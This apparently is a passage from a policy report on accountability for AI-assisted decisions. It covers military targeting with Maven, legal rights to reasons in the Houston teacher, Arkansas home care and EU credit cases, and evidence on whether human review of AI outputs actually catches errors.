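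Until those findings appear, nobody outside the military can say how much Maven contributed. A manual process could have made the same mistake, since the faulty record was years old. Similarly, in 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on databases that did not show its new location. But Bloomberg's sources said that work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes, and slower work might have given someone time to check a recent photograph.

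Minab is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because anyone who uses old military records can foresee that some of the buildings have changed. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, saying that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but the mission could reach this view about what people knew without establishing how Maven ranked the site.

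So far, nobody has answered publicly for the strike on the school. Congress has asked questions, but the Pentagon has declined to answer them publicly while it investigates. President Trump first said he believed Iran had hit the school, and more recently doubted that anybody would ever "be able to say what happened there". But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible. If they are right, the public lacks an explanation mainly because the government has withheld it, not because AI is opaque.

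### What a commander must know

Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. A commander can meet this standard without knowing how Maven produces a recommendation, but must be able to justify the target. That requires knowing what evidence shows that the building is military, how old that evidence is, and whether anyone has compared it with recent images.

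Wood and Rebera give an example in which this works. An opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human reviews the video and sees no weapon, and nobody gets hurt. The reviewer never learns why the system made the mistake. At Minab, a reviewer could have made a similar check with a satellite image.

The commander does need to know what the system checks and what it leaves to people. Someone who believes that Maven flags stale records will reasonably spend less time looking for them. If Maven actually leaves that check to people, stale records may be missed. A commander can learn what the system checks from the contract, the manual and a few tests with deliberately outdated records, without studying the model's internal numbers.

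Another open question is whether the system has made strikes safer. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check afterwards, since a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI can't tell whether it is making things better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

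A senior commander can't personally verify 1,000 targets. If each check took only ten minutes, one person would need about 167 hours, and 20 people would need a little over eight. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the US military's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Defense Department. The group at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

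Whoever approved the school as a target should be able to say what evidence they had seen. The senior commander should be able to show that the approvers had enough time, current images and the authority to remove a target. Those who cut the teams and demanded an overwhelming first day should have to defend those decisions. Because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, the pace of the opening attack was also a choice, and the people who made it can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse.

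Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated check could well have identified a school that had its own website. But a commander who relies on such checks will need to know how often they miss a school, and will be no better able to answer for the next strike if everyone again assumes the software has done the checking.

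## The duty to give reasons to the people affected

Congress can question the Pentagon, and a tribunal can question a benefits office, but the person a decision affects often gets only a letter. Suppose a man asks the benefits office for an advance, and the reply says that an automated assessment did not support his request. The office was right to refuse him, because he is on a full-time college course and the office's rules exclude full-time students, but the letter doesn't mention the course.

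He has lost no money that he was entitled to, but the office has still treated him badly. American constitutional law recognises this kind of wrong. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that two pupils whom Chicago schools had suspended without a proper hearing could recover nominal damages of up to one dollar, even if the suspensions were justified.

The man has no way to tell whether the office was right. If its records had confused an evening class with a full-time course, he would have received the same letter. Nobody knows in advance which refusals are mistaken, so the office has to give reasons to everyone it refuses so that those wrongly refused can object. This is the most widely accepted argument for a right to reasons, but it would matter less if an independent body rechecked every refusal without needing the applicant's help.

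### Planning a life around the rules

The man also can't plan around the rule. If he knew about it, he could switch to a part-time course or save money before term. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Bram Vaassen (2022) makes this the basis of an argument about autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. Vaassen imagines that a system called GOV-1 selects all candidates for government jobs. It is unbiased and more reliable than any alternative. Rejected applicants can ask for a review without AI, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme.

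Even if a system is accurate and its decisions can be appealed, the student still needs to know which changes in the input would change the result. Vaassen therefore defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they can't grasp what causes its outcomes. A cause here is something that would alter the outcome, or its probability, if it changed while the other causes stayed the same. On this view, a list of which nodes in a network switched on would be true but useless to an applicant, as would a pattern that holds only for a tiny group of people. Vaassen thinks researchers could find the useful patterns by testing a system from outside, though they can mistake a correlation for a cause this way.

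Students choose courses years before they apply, so an explanation in a rejection letter comes too late for much of their planning. The argument therefore implies that the government would have to publish its criteria beforehand and keep them fairly stable, although engineers may want to retrain the system every few months. Publishing the criteria could also make the system less accurate. If exchange programmes merely happen to attract people who are good at government work, students who join one to improve their chances with GOV-1 won't become any better at the job.

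### Reasons and mere authority

Suppose the benefits office announced that it would refuse every form filled in with green ink. An applicant could contest a mistake about the ink and easily buy a blue pen. But the office would still wrong anyone it refused, because it could give them no good reason to accept the rule.

The philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a right to justification, meaning that those who impose rules on others owe them reasons they could accept. A student who learns why the office excludes full-time students can argue that the rule is unfair, or vote for a party that would change it. If the office tells him only the result, it expects him to obey simply because it has the power to decide.

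Accurate information about how a system works may be enough for people to contest errors and make plans, but only a justification can show them that a decision deserves acceptance.

An office may worry that giving reasons will teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. This can justify withholding what prompted it to examine a request, but not why it refused the request. The office can tell someone that her payslips are forged without saying why it checked them.

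### Formulaic reasons from human officials

Human officials often give poor reasons too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes the typical American denial letter as boilerplate that cites obscure criteria, and notes that claimants often don't know what evidence would have helped them. It may therefore seem unfair to ask AI for better reasons than officials give.

However, a standard phrase can be a good reason. "Your savings are above the limit" may appear in thousands of letters, and each recipient can check it against a bank statement. Similarly, hiring committees say that a candidate's references were unconvincing without describing the mental processes that led to that judgment. "You do not meet our criteria" gives the recipient nothing to check, so it is inadequate whether a person or a program chose it. Vaassen points out that the autonomy argument applies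 equally to human decisions, so it involves no double standard. Many offices already fail to give proper reasons, which is an argument for improving their letters.

### The Houston teachers

In 2011 the Houston school district began to rate teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. The district didn't calculate the ratings itself. It bought them from SAS, a software company whose system, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. EVAAS then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty:

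$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{value-added score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

Teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The district made low value-added scores one of its grounds for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, between 20% and 25% of them left.

SAS treated its program as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Their expert received far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce them either. It had also told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one score. To do so, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district,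 which might change everyone else's results.

In the case's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether this met the constitutional requirement of due process. Under earlier decisions, a school district that dismisses a teacher must explain the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court found that unfair. Smith thought the teachers were in one respect worse off, since drug tests are at least a widely accepted method.

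The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. The remedy was to drop the policy and keep the secrets protected. He also thought teachers needed an exact copy of the calculation, because a difference of 0.01 could change a rating. The district also said that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith wrote that, given the district's targets for removing low scorers, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score.

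He therefore allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but did not make a final ruling that the district had broken the law. He rejected the teachers' other claims. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal, but the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores were correlated with one measure of effectiveness. Smith also found that the policy was not unconstitutionally vague and did not violate the teachers' right to equal treatment.

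The two sides settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

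The decision is narrow, because Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly, using the right data and working software. To check this, the teachers needed to be able to recalculate their scores. If SAS had opened its files and the recalculated scores had all matched, this due process claim would have failed, even if the scores were a poor guide to who taught well.

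### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead. It allocated hours for about 8,000 people, according to Associated Press (2018). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) gives the figure as more than 7,000 and says that 47% of participants lost hours, which would be at least 3,300 people.

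One of them was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The state cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. During the trial, the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, found that the state's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. Federal judge D. Price Marshall ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. The ruling covered only her case, but the department promised to fix the problem for everyone.

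Jacobs's lawyers needed to know which category the faulty software had put her in and why, so that they could compare its findings with her condition. Rerunning the software would have put her in the same wrong category. In 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm for a different reason. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge found that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the new method, so the public had no proper chance to discuss it before it took effect.

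Legal Aid of Arkansas reported that in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later lawsuit about cuts to the same programme. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes a similar challenge in Nebraska to an algorithm that cuts home care for people with developmental disabilities.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, the right to reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person give their view, contest the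 decision and obtain human intervention. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

When Vaassen wrote in 2022, many scholars thought that these articles entitled people only to a vague description of the system. The word "solely" also seemed to let an organisation avoid these rules by giving a person a minor part in the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since largely closed both gaps.

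The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank wouldn't be able to explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. A company that supplied a benefits office with fraud scores could be in the same position as SCHUFA if officers nearly always followed them. The office's refusals probably would not be automated decisions if it hid the scores from the staff who approve or refuse requests, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does.

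The second ruling began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was actually good. The judgment, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

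If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule exempting trade secrets from the right to an explanation. CK could therefore learn more than the Houston teachers, whose district said it didn't have the secrets because SAS kept them.

The ruling requires what this report calls retracing in outline. The company has to report what really affected the score, but needn't defend the score as a good reason to refuse a phone contract. Engineers can follow the Court's suggestion about different data even with an opaque network, by rerunning the network with one input changed. It is less clear whether the result would satisfy the duty to describe the principles "actually applied" when nobody knows what those principles are.

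Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People can ask an organisation for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and the role an AI system played in it. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring or for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

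It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, and the EU adopted the change as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the following July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying and governing these high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and does not appear among the amendments listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so formally it has applied since August 2026. However, a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A claimant could reply that lawmakers delayed those rules but not the right to an explanation. Anyone who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be safer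 relying on the GDPR if it covers their case.

Article 86 requires an organisation to explain its decision and the system's part in it. It doesn't require anyone to retrace or replay the output, but it comes closer to requiring a justification. Even so, an office that refused someone purely because of a score could truthfully say that the score was the main element, and that person would still not have a good reason for the refusal.

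### What American lenders must explain

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but its rules on lending are older and in some ways more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. These must be factors that the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

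The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way to choose them when a lender awards points for each factor. Suppose an applicant receives $s_i$ points for factor $i$, and people who only just qualified received $\bar{s}_i$ on average. The lender can report the factors with the largest shortfalls:

$$\bar{s}_i - s_i$$

If borderline applicants averaged 40 points for payment history and 20 for time in a job, an applicant who got 15 for each fell short by 25 points on the first and 5 on the second. Payment history therefore comes first among the reasons.

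A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders have to estimate each factor's contribution, using methods that can give different answers for the same case. Two lenders using the same model on identical applicants might therefore give different reasons. The rule requires lenders to retrace the decision in part, because the reasons they give must be the real ones. But they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or show that it is a fair sign of risk.

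In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty remains because it is in the statute and the regulation. A November 2025 proposal to rewrite parts of Regulation B dealt with discrimination and did not change the duty to give reasons.

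| Rule | What the person can obtain | Retrace | Replay | Justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Which data the system used, and how | In outline | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | No | No | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | In part |
| US credit law | The principal factors behind a refusal | In part | No | No |
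| Due process in Houston | A way to verify the calculation | No | Yes | No |
| Court order in Arkansas | Specific written reasons for the cut | In part | No | In part |

### Whether AI could make government easier to scrutinise

None of these rules fully secures the third ground, being governed by reasons. Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could help American government give better reasons. Caputo argues that government has needed experts to deal with complicated problems since Congress created a commission to regulate the railways in 1887, but courts and the public have struggled to understand what the experts do. Judges responded by checking procedure, such as whether an agency had kept a record and answered objections. The procedures then became a burden. It recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an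 air quality standard.

Caputo argues that the Supreme Court has tried to make government easier to understand by simplifying it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Court ended the protection from presidential removal that Congress had given the heads of expert agencies. Caputo thinks this sacrifices expertise, and would rather use AI to make complicated decisions easier to understand. A court could ask an AI system which assumptions a regulation depends on. A claimant could get a letter saying which medical evidence was missing instead of boilerplate. Correcting a faulty model would also improve every case it handles, whereas correcting one official among thousands changes little.

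Caputo proposes three legal changes to control AI used in this way:

- Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each system, covering its purpose, data, test results, versions and the officials responsible for it.
- A sufficiently important update to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to follow a formal process.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems, rather than to their expertise.

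The requirement for important updates would help people plan, because an agency couldn't quietly replace the criteria they had prepared for. The dossier would have helped the Houston teachers by recording versions and any limits a supplier placed on access. But it would mostly be useful for replaying outputs and measuring a system's track record. Caputo doesn't require the system to be explainable, so if courts deferred to a good audit without also insisting on a reason in each case, an honest claimant could lose because the system was usually right about other people.

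Caputo recognises another risk with the individual letters, which is that the reason a model writes may not be the real one. Caputo replies that the same is true of human officials. But people can see that an official's boilerplate explains little, while a detailed, sympathetic and false explanation could persuade someone with a good case not to appeal.

American courts already have a principle that could reduce this risk. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they judge an agency's decision by the grounds the agency relied on at the time, and don't accept better ones invented later. An office could apply the same principle by settling its reasons before it decides. A model could draft the reasons, but an officer would have to check them against the file and refuse the claim only if the reasons justified refusal.

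The philosopher John Danaher is more pessimistic. In 2016 he argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedures that produce them. He thought governments lose some of this legitimacy when they rely on algorithms that people can't follow, even if their decisions improve. Something like this happened in Idaho, where a formula cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42%. People could appeal, but according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's result.

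Fries, who designed the Arkansas algorithm, disagrees that everyone should be able to understand such systems. He says his washing machine isn't simple either, and that at some point people will have to trust the experts. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean. Jacobs's son could see that she needed more help, but he couldn't see whether the state had misjudged her condition or had decided to give everyone in her condition less. He needed to know which, because he would have had to challenge a misjudgment with medical evidence and a general cut through politics.

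Danaher's worry is justified when an office uses an output in place of a reason, as in Idaho. It is weaker when officials use an opaque system to find facts they can check and then explain. Caputo's proposals are therefore most promising for decisions with stated criteria, such as whether someone's savings exceed a limit. They would help the woman with the score of 0.93 less. A language model could write her a clear and courteous letter, but her file contains no adequate ground for refusing her, so the office would have to find one or pay her.

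## Whether human review of AI outputs works

Most institutions deal with outputs they can't explain by requiring a person to approve them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government systems. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

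### What a reviewer needs

To correct a system's errors, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, enough competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse the output. They also need information from outside the system, such as payslips or a call to an employer, because someone who sees only a score of 0.93 has nothing to compare it with. Liu and Xu add that the refusal has to take effect, so a doctor who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it in the record. The reviewer must also not be penalized for refusing, whether through a missed target or a reprimand. If any of these conditions is missing, a reviewer may approve almost everything and still take the blame when an output is wrong.

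The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text from July 2026, sets out what a system's developer must make possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisation that uses the system. Together they meet some of the conditions:

| Condition | What the Act asks for |
|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned, though it could count as "necessary support" |
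| Competence | Reviewers with competence and training, who can understand the system's capacities and limits |
| Independent information | Not mentioned, except that two people must separately verify a remote biometric identification |
| Authority to refuse | Reviewers with authority, who can disregard, override or reverse an output |
| No penalty for refusing | Not mentioned |

Article 14 also requires developers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But reviewers can know about the bias and still defer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. A developer can add an on-screen warning, but only the benefits office can give its staff more than three minutes for each request.

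Regulators may also find it hard to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests were not designed for such a requirement. Regulators have until December 2027 to prepare for one group of high-risk systems and until August 2028 for the other, according to the *Article 14* page of an online edition of the EU AI Act.

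### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green argues that people can't reliably do the job that oversight rules give them, so the rules make flawed systems look safe without correcting their flaws.

The first step rests largely on research into automation bias, which psychologists first described in aviation. People make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice against the evidence. Training reduces but doesn't eliminate the bias, which persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

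Green thinks human review works poorly partly because of the task itself. An office usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

For the second step, Green discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy but thought judges' discretion was an adequate safeguard. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. Austria's employment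 service was similarly inconsistent, praising its algorithm as objective and precise but describing it as a mere second opinion when critics objected.

Green's argument is most persuasive when reviewers have only the information the system has. An officer who knows that an address belongs to a women's refuge has useful information the system lacks, even if the system is more accurate on average. Green acknowledges one study of this kind, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. So Green goes too far in concluding that an institution should fix or abandon any system it wouldn't trust without frequent overrides, because a system may be useful even if it lacks facts that staff can easily find.

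The second step still holds despite this objection, because few institutions have checked whether their own staff are more like the child welfare workers or the judges. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a system.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Researchers have run many experiments in which people work with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

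$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}$$

People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

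| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

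Most of this AI was older than today's language models. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks.

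An office deciding whether to buy a system should compare staff who have it with staff who don't. To decide whether to keep the review step, it should compare the reviewed outputs with the system's own. Many studies report only the first comparison, and staff with the system can do better than staff without it even when their review makes the system's outputs worse.

### How often reviewers accept wrong outputs

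Medicine has the most direct evidence, because researchers can plant errors in cases whose right answer they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

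The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's 76.1%. The second group received sound advice in three cases and advice with a planted error in the other three. If the cases were equally hard and the second group did as well as the first when the advice was sound, its physicians were right about 62% of the time when the advice contained an error. They would then have followed the planted error in at most 38% of those cases.

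Other studies found higher rates of accepting wrong AI suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, so they accepted at most 60% of the wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

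These radiologists had just seen the system get ten mammograms in a row right, and it then got 12 of 40 wrong. Real systems may be wrong much less often, which would give reviewers more reason to relax. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital or an office. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, people defer to an algorithm more as its outputs become harder to check independently. That makes human review less reliable for opaque systems, whose outputs are hard to check.

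Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help people on balance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the feedback would help overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among the students in the study.

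AI can help human reviewers when they are able to check its findings. Courts often rule for a company in a debt case simply because the debtor never replied, but someone should still check that the company's documents are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helped reviewers check each legal requirement and pointed them to the relevant passages, so they could check its findings against the documents. Their accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. An officer who is given only a fraud score can't check it in this way.

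### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 requests, each of which should be either paid or refused, and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers look at every decision. They catch 30% of the errors, which is within the range of the medical experiments, and overturn 1% of the correct decisions. They therefore fix 60 errors and leave 140, but they also create 98 new errors from the 9,800 correct decisions. The office ends up with 238 wrong decisions, 38 more than if nobody had reviewed them.

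Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

With an error rate of 2%, reviewers must be at least 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one just to break even. These reviewers are only 30 times as likely to. Several changes would reverse the result:

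| Arrangement | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Review as described | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 0.5% | 140 | 49 | 189 |
| Reviewers see only the 1,000 riskiest cases, which contain 120 of the errors | 164 | 9 | 173 |
| System makes 500 errors instead of 200 | 350 | 95 | 445 (500 without review) |

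The last row shows that review can become harmful simply because the system improves. With these reviewers, that happens when the system's error rate falls below about 3.2%. An office that introduced review when its system was poor should therefore retest the review after every major update.

Choosing which cases to review helps a great deal, and it would also give reviewers ten times as long for each case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. Risky cases are hard to find, because a system may assign high confidence to a wrong output, and those errors would never reach a person.

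The sum also counts all errors equally. If a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision, the original review is worth having despite the higher total. That could easily be the case if the office reviewed only refusals, because a wrongful refusal would leave someone without money for food, while wrongly overturning a refusal would cost the office one payment.

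### Less review without more reversals

If reviewers catch few errors, an institution may lose little by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

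The number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of changes, and each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, although the number of reversals per developer rose. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

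This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it shows that reduced human review doesn't always lead to more reversals. It is weaker evidence that the human reviews had been useless, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with no limit on its spending on AI tools.

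The company is not the only one reviewing less. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

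A benefits office should be cautious about following the example of software teams. Faulty software often fails visibly, and engineers can restore the old version, but a wrongful refusal may never appear in the office's figures if the claimant doesn't appeal.

### Repairing the review

One proposal is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the output. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions, but it doesn't remove the bias. Participants in the radiography study answered before they saw any AI feedback, and wrong feedback still made them less accurate.

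The office can prevent this by hiding the output from the first reviewer. Suppose that officers judge the 10,000 requests alone and are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the system's. They will agree with 40 of its 200 errors and disagree with it in 2,120 cases, most of which the system got right. The office could give the disagreements to a second person with time to telephone employers. If that person is right 95% of the time, 106 errors remain among the disagreements, for a total of 146. This process leaves fewer errors than no review as long as the second person is right more than about 92.5% of the time.

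It would also take a lot of time, since officers would have to judge every request from scratch. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should report how much time and effort such gains require as well as how large they are, because a small improvement may not be worth prolonged deliberation or constant monitoring. The office could reduce the work by using blind judgements only for refusals.

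Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when an official overrides the system, which makes agreeing the easier choice. The office could instead require a written reason when an officer approves a refusal, and require it to cite something in the file. The officer in the original case could not have written such a reason. But at three minutes each, reasons for 10,000 decisions would take 500 hours, and officers in a hurry may paste in whatever the system wrote. Green lists written justification among the measures that still need evaluation.

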